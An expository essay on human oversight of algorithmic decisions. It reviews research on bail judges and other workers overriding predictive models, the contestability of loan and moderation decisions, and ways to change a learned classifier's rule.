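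Judges may make some of these overrides because they want to release more or fewer people, even if they agree with the algorithm about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

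That question is hard to answer because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new offence outside. When a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody knows how that person would have behaved if released. Leaving these defendants out would bias the comparison, because judges don't choose whom to detain at random.

The researchers dealt with this problem by using the court's rota, which assigned judges more or less at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. If one judge released nearly all the defendants whose scores fell below some cut-off, the misconduct rate among those released was close to the rate for everyone below the cut-off, including those whom other judges detained. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of the group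 the judge released, fitted a line, and extended it to the point where everyone is released. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of the judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. If the court had released everyone, the estimated misconduct rate would have been 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among those it did release, but that difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

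The results depend on extending the line correctly, but at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm in a version of the analysis that relied on this less. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse, so a willingness to tolerate more missed court dates in order to prevent more violent crime does not seem to explain the finding. The algorithm was not unusually strong, since a more sophisticated machine-learning model using the same inputs outperformed 95% of judges.

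### What the better judges did

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. To see why, the researchers divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and used its inputs in much the same way, which suggests that they differed in how they used private information.

Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. After weaker judges handled the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unconnected defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate barely changed after such cases. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and what the defendant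 could afford to pay.

Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive. Stronger judges more often attached conditions to a release, such as treatment for drug or alcohol problems, so some of their advantage may have come from helping defendants stay out of trouble rather than from better predicting who would.

A court would also struggle to identify which judges to trust with overrides. Neither years of experience nor past work as a prosecutor predicted whether a judge was in the stronger group. Only past police work did, and former officers were less likely to be in it.

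Other research gives little reason to think that these judges were unusually bad. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from the evidence available at the time that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in ways that make outcomes worse. This weakens the case for laws that require someone to be able to override an algorithm. A later section discusses those laws. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, an algorithm alone, and people assisted by the algorithm. The assisted people did best in 16 of the articles.

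### Workers who caught a faulty score

The best evidence of people correcting a model comes from a technical fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child welfare hotline staff a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely the children are to be removed from their home or to be the subject of another call. The staff decide whether to *screen in* a call, which means sending a social worker to investigate. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

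The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so part of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

Workers screened in 66% of all calls the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled by mistake. The difference was larger when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Workers screened in calls that should have been mandatory at about the same rate, however low the displayed score was.

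The investigations suggest that these were good choices. In the same band of scores, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose risk the tool had underestimated and whom a worker had screened in, compared with 15% of the other families investigated.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think this worked because staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family's history was intact. Staff had also learned the job before the tool was introduced. New staff who had always worked with it might have noticed less.

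This does not show that the overrides met the break-even condition. Workers departed from the score more often when it was wrong, but so did the worker in the invented example. Workers also accepted more than half of the mistaken mandatory labels. When they closed a call, no investigation followed to show whether they were right, so the evidence has the same gap as it does for detained defendants.

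The case for screening in a low-scoring call is stronger because missing a child who needs help is much worse than an unnecessary investigation. If it is nine times as bad, investigating is worthwhile when the chance that the child needs help is above one in ten. Even the 15% group exceeds that threshold, if we treat a score of 11 to 15 as advice not to investigate and count an investigation as justified when the county opened a case.

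The hotline staff also had an advantage over the bail judges, because their tool was using wrong data and they could look up the right data. A worker only had to notice a history of earlier calls to see that a low score was suspicious. The bail algorithm generally had its facts right, so to improve on its prediction a judge had to know something else relevant or weigh the same facts better.

### Facts missing from the data

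Workers in other trades often do have information that the model lacks. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe and interviewed staff about why they overruled the program's forecasts. Bakers overruled them deliberately, based partly on what they saw and sensed on the spot, which the system did not take into account. They also had motives that make little economic sense but are central to baking as a craft.

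These reasons are evidence against the idea that people overrule algorithms only out of unconscious bias, but they don't show that the bakers' numbers were more accurate. For the second kind of reason, accuracy may be the wrong test. A baker who makes more of a slow-selling loaf out of pride in it is not trying to predict sales, so a sales forecast can't show that the decision was a mistake. It is up to the chain's owners whether to pay for the unsold bread.

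*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a survey of recent papers in *Management Science*, describes a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at a US chain of car parts shops. Profits rose by 4.92% on average when staff could adjust the forecasts that went into the ordering algorithm. Their judgement helped most with high-margin parts, parts from large suppliers and parts with little sales history. The last result fits the arithmetic above, since a model with few past sales to learn from should be easier to improve on.

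The same survey describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues on loan applications, in which people working with an algorithm did better than either alone. They gained most when they looked for signs of inconsistency in the algorithm's output and overrode it for that reason. An operator can check for such inconsistencies, which partly makes up for the missing rule.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency to receive their cases from a manager or from an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm chose, because managers had been giving the complex cases to experienced analysts. The experiment did not test overrides, but it suggests that managers could have improved the algorithm's lists if the agency had let them correct them. The agency might also be able to add experience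 and complexity to the algorithm, if it records them.

### Averaging one's own view with the model's

Even people with useful private information may use it badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to split the difference between their own prediction and the algorithm's, in the same proportion every time. They call this *naive advice weighting*. If *h* is the person's own prediction, *m* is the model's, and *w* is the weight the person puts on their own, the final prediction is:

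*w* × *h* + (1 − *w*) × *m*

The problem is that *w* stays the same whether or not the person knows something that isn't in the model's data. For example, a hypothetical shopkeeper always uses a weight of one half. On an ordinary day, the model correctly forecasts sales of 100 loaves and the shopkeeper guesses 80. The shopkeeper orders 90 and runs out, having given the guess too much weight. The next day there is a street festival, which is not in the model's data. The model again forecasts 100, and the shopkeeper correctly expects 140 but orders only 120, having given the guess too little weight.

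A better method is to start from the model's forecast and adjust it only for factors missing from the model's data. The shopkeeper would order 100 on the ordinary day and 140 on the next, adding 40 for the festival.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants did tend to average in this way, and it raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which inputs the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even though they could not see how it combined them. In a third, steering participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm cut the error by 34%.

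These were online tasks, and employees who know their products may behave differently. Still, a list of the model's inputs is easy to provide, and it lets any operator with private information check whether the model has already taken that information into account. For example, a shopkeeper who doesn't know whether the forecast includes the festival can't tell whether to add 40 loaves or none.

The benefit of further explanation is less clear. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* finds that explanations have generally not improved people's oversight. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that workers might have spotted the false zeros if the hotline tool had shown the values it used, but that they might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

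### Limiting overrides

If people override too often but have some sense of which predictions are wrong, an organization could let them override only a few. The worker in the earlier example overrode 100 predictions and ended up with 40 fewer correct decisions. If the model was wrong in 14 of the 20 cases where the worker felt surest, overriding only those 20 would have corrected 14 mistakes and introduced 6, raising the number of correct decisions from 850 to 858. The worker's net loss would then have come entirely from the other 80 overrides.

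Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested a cap on overrides at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 vending machines, where an AI system decides how much of each product to restock. They randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups. The first group could not override the system, the second could override it freely, and the third could make at most two downward overrides per machine, so workers in that group had to choose which quantities to cut.

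| Arrangement | Inventory, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm found |

When workers could override freely, they cleared out unsold stock but also removed products that customers would have bought. Capping them at two overrides kept about two-thirds of the reduction in stock without the lost sales. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to workers using their limited overrides on more suitable products. The benefits of the cap were largest for experienced workers and for products whose sales were still growing.

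The experiment does not show that a cap of two corrections is right elsewhere. A cap is also a poor fit for events that affect many products at once. If a school closes for the holidays, every product in its machine will sell less, but a worker who knows this can correct the predictions for only two. The near hard stop on warfarin failed for a related reason. Its designers had made unforeseen exceptions too hard to enter. A company with a cap could let workers separately report events that affect a whole machine.

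A company can also block particular overrides instead of capping their number. At Zalando, a European online fashion shop, algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, describes two field experiments there, covering more than 700,000 products, on how overrides affect the company's results. In the first, the company blocked overrides on products where a profit forecast predicted that the overrides would do badly. This is more selective than a cap, but it uses a second model to decide when people may correct the first. When an override is blocked, the manager can't use private information that both models lack.

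An organization can also decide in advance which cases should reach a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people checking facts respond too little to an AI system's confident predictions, mainly because they overrate their own information. The best policy in the study let the system decide the cases it was confident about and left the uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the system's prediction added almost nothing.

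McLaughlin and Spiess similarly argue for giving no recommendation in some cases where people judge well unaided, because a recommendation can pull them away from a good decision. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not get a recommendation, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40% in borderline cases. In McLaughlin and Spiess's online experiment with a made-up hiring task, people did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they would follow it only when unsure. With it, they did better than both people alone and the best algorithm alone.

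Sorting cases by confidence works only if the confidence is justified. A model's confidence can be just as high when some of its inputs are wrongly recorded as zero as when they are all correct. In Allegheny County, workers screened in around 30% of the calls that the tool had wrongly given its lowest scores, and a much smaller share of the calls that deserved those scores. If the county had closed low-scoring calls automatically, nobody would have looked at the wrongly scored families until someone found the fault in the database.

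## Contesting a decision made by a learned model

A family that the Allegheny tool scored too high would know its own history better than any hotline worker. But the family could point out the mistake only if it knew that the county had scored it and what data the county had used. People affected by such decisions are often in this position.

When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the bank might tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. This is *recourse*, advice on what people could change about themselves to get a different decision next time. Such advice assumes the current decision is correct. An applicant who thinks the bank has made a mistake needs *contestability*, the ability to challenge the decision as wrong and have it reversed.

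*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestability by whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. In recourse, an applicant who would not have repaid changes her circumstances until she would, and the bank then approves her. Contestability applies when she would have repaid all along, so the bank corrects its decision.

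Recourse and contestation also call for different information. Recourse is useful only if it concerns something a person can change, such as getting another internship before reapplying for a job. But a complaint about discrimination usually concerns race, age or something else that people can't change. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, conclude that a single explanation can't be expected to serve both purposes. Also, if a bank wrongly rejects someone and offers her only recourse, she has to make up for the bank's mistake.

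### What counts as a wrong decision

Suppose that a bank lends to anyone whose estimated probability of repaying is above 80%. An invented applicant, Ruth, gets an estimate of 74%, so the bank rejects her. Freiesleben and colleagues compare an actual decision like this one with two standards. If 1 means "approve" and 0 means "reject", the three decisions are:

- Normatively correct: *d**(*i*) = *y*, where *y* is 1 if person *i* would repay and 0 if not
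- Epistemically correct: *d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, and 0 otherwise
- Actual: *d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, and 0 otherwise

Here *x* stands for the true facts about Ruth that the model is meant to use, and *p*(*x*) is the real probability that somebody with those facts repays. The bank has only the facts on its record, *x̃*, and the model's estimate of the probability, *p̂*, and either may be wrong. The threshold *τ* is 0.8 and reflects how much risk of a wrong decision the bank accepts.

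A decision is "normatively correct" if it fits the bank's principle of lending to people who will repay, whether or not that principle is just. A decision can meet only one of the two standards. If 90% of people with an applicant's features repay, approving her is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect if she then loses her job and defaults. Approving someone with every fact against him would be normatively correct if he won the lottery and repaid, even though the bank could not have known he would.

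Freiesleben and colleagues use these standards to define four levels of contestability.

| Level | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank misjudged whether this person would repay: *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *d**(*i*) |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision differs from the one this person's true features justify: *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *d*(*x*) |
| Somewhere contestability | The model gives a wrong decision for some possible person with similar features |
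| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model gives a wrong probability for some possible person with similar features, though the decisions may all be right |

Normative and epistemic errors give the bank a reason to reverse its decision about Ruth, because they concern that decision. A "somewhere" error gives the bank very little reason to do so, because most models are wrong about somebody.

### What explanations can prove

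*Explainable AI* is a family of methods for showing what a model's output depends on. Many scholars have hoped that it would help people contest decisions. A loan applicant could compare an explanation with common sense about lending and object if the two conflict. Freiesleben and colleagues examined what she could prove this way with three popular methods, assuming that her common sense is right. That assumption favors the applicant, because common sense can be wrong. For example, a lender can have good reason to accept an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old, even though people may expect it to treat two nearly identical applicants alike.

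The message about $5,000 more income is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a small change to a person's data that would have changed the decision. To illustrate this, the researchers trained a model on German credit records. It rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382. Asking for 38 more can hardly turn a bad risk into a good one, so one decision must be wrong. The applicant has found an error close to her own case, but she hasn't shown that her rejection was the error, because the acceptance could be wrong instead.

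This model was a decision tree that the researchers had let grow without limit, and it classified 68% of the test cases correctly. Accepting everybody would have done slightly better, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks. The example makes the logic clear, but it doesn't show how often lenders' models behave like this.

*LIME*, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, shows in which direction each fact pushes the estimate. It generates many imaginary people similar to the applicant, runs them through the model and fits a weighted sum to the results:

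*g*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … 

A positive weight means that a higher value of that feature raises the estimate for people like her. For the same German applicant, the loan amount had a positive weight, as if larger loans were easier to repay. If larger loans are harder to repay, and the weighted sum fits the model closely enough, some of the model's estimates for similar applicants must be wrong. But a wrong estimate still leads to the right decision if it falls on the correct side of the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues construct a case with a threshold of 50%, in which a person's true probability is 60% and the model's estimate is 80%. For this person and everyone similar, the model's estimates fall as the true probability rises, but its decisions are still correct.

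An *anchor* is a set of conditions that nearly guarantees the model's decision for similar people, whatever else is true of them. A second, simpler model rejected everyone who had a low code for the state of their current account and wanted a loan for more than 31.5 months. Someone might object that applicants with enough savings should get such a loan anyway. If that objection is right, the model is wrong about the ten people in the training data who had those savings and met the anchor's conditions, but it may still be right about others whom the anchor covers.

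Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample for anchors involves a person who meets the anchor's conditions but not those of the common-sense rule. An applicant who met both would have a stronger argument than they allow. If her savings were a sufficient reason to accept her, her rejection would be wrong. But the anchor doesn't show that they were sufficient, and she would have difficulty proving it.

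### Correcting the record

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision about a particular person. The simplest is an *incorrect feature value*, meaning a wrong fact in the data. Suppose the bank's record shows that Ruth has missed two loan payments, but one of them belongs to another woman with the same name. Correcting the record raises the model's estimate from 74% to 83%, which changes the result from rejection to approval, so the bank should reverse its decision.

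This argument assumes that the model is right, but Ruth doesn't have to prove that. The bank already relies on the model, so it could reject her corrected application only by doubting the model. If the correction had raised her estimate to just 78%, she would have found a real mistake but still been refused the loan.

People can sometimes guess why a decision went against them. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Lance Brown Eyes had a good idea why Facebook suspended his account, because the company had a "real name" policy at the time. Ruth, by contrast, may not know that the bank looked at missed payments.

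Huang and Grote give the example of a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank rejects because its record of her debts is out of date. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention her debt-to-income ratio. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank simply ask her to check the record. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that she should see the record, and add that she should be able to run a limited number of alternative inputs through the model to learn whether a correction would change the decision.

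### Facts the model never used

Suppose that correcting the record does raise Ruth's estimate only to 78%. She has just signed a contract for a permanent job, but the model has no field for this. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact *overruling evidence* if taking it into account changes the correct decision. If *e* stands for Ruth's contract, the condition is:

*d*(*x*) ≠ *d*(*x*, *e*)

For example, the bank might find 50 earlier applicants who had similar data and a new permanent contract. If 45 of them repaid, Ruth's probability of repaying is about 90%, and the bank should approve her. What the bank now knows makes her rejection wrong, even though it was correct given the facts in the model.

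Banks rarely have files this convenient. Ruth would normally have to persuade a loan officer that the contract matters enough, and the officer would have to remember that applicants volunteer good news more readily than bad.

An applicant may also lack the knowledge to make the argument. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. To object, he would need to know that his diet led to the prediction, why diet normally matters, and why his illness makes him an exception.

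Freiesleben and colleagues defend the use of extra evidence with a theorem that giving an ideal model more facts never increases its average number of wrong decisions. This is true for a threshold of 50% but can fail for others. Suppose the bank has 100 applicants who each have an 82% chance of repaying. With a threshold of 80%, it approves them all, and about 18 default. New evidence then shows that 50 of them have a 90% chance and the other 50 a 74% chance. The bank now approves only the first group, of whom about 5 default, and rejects the second, of whom about 37 would have repaid, for a total of about 42 mistakes instead of 18.

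The extra evidence still leaves the bank better off. A threshold of 80% makes sense if a default costs the bank four times as much as turning away a customer who would have repaid. If each lost customer counts as 1 and each default as 4, the total cost falls from 72 to 57. But the extra evidence can also lead the bank to reject more people who would have repaid. An applicant who has already been rejected, such as Ruth, can only gain from extra evidence.

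### When equally good models disagree

A model's training depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. If the bank repeats the training with different choices, it may get a model that is just as accurate overall but disagrees with the first one about Ruth. Such disagreement between equally well-supported models is called *predictive multiplicity*. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this as a third kind of evidence for reversing a decision.

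Suppose Ruth's corrected record is accurate and she has no further evidence. The bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, and 40 of them would approve her while 60 would not. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong decision about her is at least as large as the smaller share:

*P*(*d̂*(*x*) ≠ *d*(*x*)) ≥ min{*P*(*d̂*(*x*) = 1), *P*(*d̂*(*x*) = 0)} = min{0.4, 0.6} = 0.4

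Whichever decision is correct, every model that made the other decision is wrong. The bank needs a fair number of models to estimate this. If it trained only two at a time, its estimate would average 24%, because the two would often agree by chance.

The 40% chance of error in Ruth's case is the chance, before the bank picks a model, that the training procedure will produce one that decides her case wrongly. It shows that the procedure is unreliable for people like her, but not that her rejection has a 40% chance of being wrong. If rejecting her is correct, every model in that 40% would have wrongly approved her, and the rejection she received was right.

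The formula also gives the same result for an applicant whom the bank approved even though 40 of the 100 models would have rejected him, and he won't contest the decision. If the bank reversed every contested rejection on which its models disagreed but left such approvals alone, it would in effect lower its approval threshold only for people who appeal.

Ruth can still object that a random number may have decided her case. The bank could largely answer this objection by averaging the estimates of all 100 models. That would help an applicant whom 70 models would approve but whom the bank rejected because it happened to use one of the other 30. That applicant has a strong claim to a reversal unless the bank has a good reason to prefer the model it used. In Ruth's case, the average might well confirm the rejection.

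Disagreement between equally good models matters more when an institution has to prove an accusation. Freiesleben and colleagues also discuss schools that use a model to detect cheating. A school should need strong evidence to punish a student, so it has a poor basis for doing so if 40 of 100 equally good models would not flag her. A bank has no comparable duty to give every borderline loan applicant the benefit of the doubt.

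The models can agree and still be wrong. They all learn from the same data, so they can share its faults, and the proof assumes that the person's record is correct. If every model received the false zeros from Allegheny County's database, they might all agree on the wrong score.

For most decisions, disagreement among models seems a better reason to have a person review the case than to reverse the decision automatically.

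### Enough for a review or enough for a reversal

Huang and Grote distinguish between evidence that is sufficient to reverse a decision, which meets their *overturn standard*, and evidence that shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, which meets their *triggering standard*. They define contestability by the triggering standard, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that justifies reversal. A strange counterfactual might therefore justify a review even if it could not overturn a rejection. But the bank couldn't grant a review for every error near an applicant's case, since nearly everyone could find one.

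The two papers also differ on what makes a decision wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside and ask whether a decision fits the facts. Huang and Grote include discrimination, and a counterfactual can be powerful evidence of it. If a company would have interviewed a candidate had he been white, with everything else the same, that suggests discrimination in his case, however accurate the model is.

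Other cases need more evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder. His rejections for low-skilled service jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. It would help his case to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. But he would also have to show that his illness had lowered his score but didn't affect how well he could do the job. Reports from his earlier jobs supported the last point.

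Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and the company may choose which one to disclose. It could tell a rejected candidate that he would have got the job with a PhD, which may be true but is no use to him. Testing each suspicious feature separately is not enough either, because a model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With *n* such features, each with one alternative value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

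Huang and Grote propose that people be allowed to ask the model a limited number of questions of their own choosing about a decision that affects them. With unlimited questions, someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Since people may not know what to ask, a case worker with legal and statistical knowledge would help them. The proposal resembles the access to alternative inputs that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, but neither paper tests its proposal with real applicants. Huang and Grote acknowledge that case workers would be expensive, and that people who learn how a model works might game it, with already privileged people able to do so most easily.

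They also expect the company to resist, because admitting errors could make it lose trust or money. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that both sides want the right decision, and leave hostile cases to future research. This matters for predictive multiplicity because a bank that wanted fewer appeals could train 100 nearly identical models and report that they all agreed. Freiesleben and colleagues want the models drawn at random from all the plausible ones, but somebody outside the bank would have to check that the bank had done this.

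### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports an online experiment on social media moderation that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the forms improved how users rated the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, so offering appeals may not make people accept an institution's decisions more readily.

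Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, got a more positive result. Their 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had rejected. The story had 24 versions, which varied in whether Kim wanted the money for a house or a holiday, whether the bank explained its decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, and whether Kim could appeal. In one form of appeal, Kim could object and send more information to the same system. In the other, a new person would decide the case afresh from the original information.

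Participants rated the procedure as fairer when Kim could appeal, and the form of the appeal made no significant difference. The option to appeal accounted for about 14% of the variation in these ratings that other factors in the experiment did not explain. Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received. The researchers found no sign that having an employee check uncertain cases made the procedure seem fairer.

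The fairness rating was an average of seven questions, one of which was about whether the decision could be corrected. The option to appeal had by far its largest effect on that question, which is unsurprising, since participants had just read whether an appeal was possible. Their answers about whether Kim had a voice in the process and any influence on the outcome were less encouraging. On a scale from −3 to 3, the averages were negative in every version:

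| | No appeal | Appeal to the same system | New decision by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Influence on the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

The two experiments' results may differ because of their settings or because of how participants encountered the appeal. Yurrita and colleagues' participants only read that someone else could appeal, and never saw the outcome of one. Neither experiment shows whether appeals correct mistakes, which matters more to someone the bank has wrongly rejected than whether the process seems fair.

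The share of appeals that succeed doesn't show how many wrongful decisions get corrected. Suppose a bank rejects 1,000 applicants, 200 of them wrongly. If 50 people appeal and 30 win, the success rate is 60%, but the bank has corrected only 15% of its wrongful rejections. If the appeal form were so long that only 10 people with overwhelming evidence appealed, and 9 of them won, the success rate would rise to 90%, but the share of wrongful rejections corrected would fall to 4.5%. To estimate how many mistakes go unchallenged, the bank would have to review a random sample of the rejections that nobody appealed.

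### Disputing the system's aims

Even a perfect appeal process of this kind would not help someone who accepts that the data and predictions are accurate but objects to what the bank does with them. This objection appears to be common. Before their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would contest about a rejected loan application. Twenty-eight mentioned the factors behind the decision or how they were weighted, and 10 mentioned the use of AI.

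Huang and Grote contrast their definition of contestability with the broader one in *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), by Alfrink and colleagues. Under the broader definition, contestability should protect people from unjust and illegitimate decisions as well as mistaken ones, by ensuring that they can get the humans in control to intervene. A decision subject could then dispute whether the bank should use the model at all. Huang and Grote prefer to treat this as a separate question, because justifying a model for a whole population requires different information than one person needs to challenge one decision.

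The distinction is useful for deciding what to tell people, but it doesn't mean they should hear only about their own case. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that they also need to know why an institution developed and deployed the system. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Alfrink and other researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. The interviewees wanted help understanding and contesting decisions, and wanted the right people to be responsible for them. The researchers recommend supporting collective as well as individual action.

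Collective action suits disputes about aims, because the outcome affects everyone. If Ruth argues that the bank should not consider her education, the officer handling her appeal probably can't change the model, and other applicants have no chance to reply. She would need to raise the issue with the people who decide what the model predicts and which facts it uses.

Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, make a similar argument about AI systems in public services, such as those that issue parking fines or decide on benefits. They call transparency meaningful only if the information relates to people's lives and gives them some way to act on it. Technical descriptions of a model often do neither. Ruth's bank could instead publish that it treats a default as four times as bad as turning away a good customer. Applicants could understand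 this without knowing how the model works, and some might want to argue for a different ratio.

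## Changing a learned model's rule

Suppose Ruth's bank publishes its ratio, and applicants persuade it that a default is only three times as bad as turning away a good customer. The bank can act on this by changing one number, lowering its approval threshold from 80% to 75%. With a corrected estimate of 78%, Ruth would now get her loan.

Most objections concern something that no single number in the model controls. If Ruth argues that the model gives too much weight to old missed payments, it contains no written rule about missed payments that the bank could rewrite. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two text-classification models, explains why this happens with filters for unsafe online content. People label thousands of examples according to a written policy, and an algorithm looks for what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe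 ones. The algorithm never receives the policy itself, so the finished filter contains only an approximation of it, spread over a large set of numbers. A developer who wants a different policy has to train the filter again.

Suppose a gaming forum forbids members to promote cheating software. A learned model scores each post from 0 to 100, and the forum removes posts that score above 70. The forum would like to keep posts in which members warn each other about a cheat, but some of these are removed too. With AutoModerator, a moderator could exempt them by adding a line to the settings, but with a learned model the staff have to choose another method.

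| Change | Who can make it | Which posts it can affect | When a new model replaces the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an exception around the model | Anyone who can write a simple filter rule | Those that meet the exception's conditions | It still works, unless it refers to the old model's scores |
| Move the threshold | Anyone with access to the settings | Those that score between the old threshold and the new one | Staff have to choose it again |
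| Correct labels and retrain | Moderators relabel, engineers train | Any | The corrected labels carry over |
| Relabel stored precedents | Moderators | Those similar to a relabelled precedent | The labels carry over, but engineers may have to recompute the similarities |
| Correct a concept inside the model | Moderators for one post, engineers for all | One post, or all that involve the concept | The list of concepts carries over, but engineers have to refit the model |
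| Edit the network's numbers | Specialists with a copy of the model | Any that produce a similar pattern inside the network | The edit disappears |
| Rewrite a policy that a language model reads | Anyone with access to the text | Any | The text carries over, but the new model may apply it differently |

### Exceptions and thresholds

An exception can apply before or after the model scores a post. The forum might publish everything on its "Report a cheater" board without scoring it, or it might hold a post for a moderator if the score is above 70 but the author has been a member for five years. A program applies such exceptions exactly as written, so staff can run them on last month's posts and list every decision the exceptions would change.

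But a program has to be able to check an exception's conditions, and it is hard to write a check for "warns readers about a cheat". If the rule allows any post containing the word "warning", people who sell cheats will soon put that word in their advertisements.

Raising the threshold from 70 to 80 restores every post that scored between the two, which might include a warning at 72 and an advertisement at 75. It can't change how the model ranks posts, so if a warning scores 90 and an advertisement 75, any threshold that keeps the warning also keeps the advertisement. Staff can test a new threshold on posts that moderators have already judged by counting how many it would wrongly remove and how many it would wrongly keep.

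### Retraining on corrected labels

The forum can change the ranking by correcting the examples the model was trained on. Moderators find the warnings among the training posts, change their labels from "remove" to "allow", and ask engineers to train a new model. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) points out that relabelling old data after a change in the guidelines is often impractical, and that the people who label it may disagree. If moderators find only half of the old warnings, the new model learns from contradictory examples.

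Suppose the forum tests both models on 10,000 posts that moderators have judged carefully. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,850 | 150 | 9,000 |
| Old model wrong | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,100 | 900 | 10,000 |

The new model makes 100 more correct decisions than the old one, but it changes 400 decisions in total. Suppose 40 of the affected authors had appealed, and the new model gets all 40 of their posts right. The other 360 changes affect people who didn't appeal, and 150 of those changes replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

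Staff can't tell from the accuracy figures alone how many decisions changed. The figures would be the same if the new model had corrected 100 mistakes and made no new ones, or if it had corrected all 1,000 old mistakes and made 900 new ones, so the number could be anything from 100 to 1,900. To find out, staff have to compare the two models post by post. They can also run both on live posts for a week and ask moderators to look at the disagreements, which would be about 4% of posts if live posts resemble the test set.

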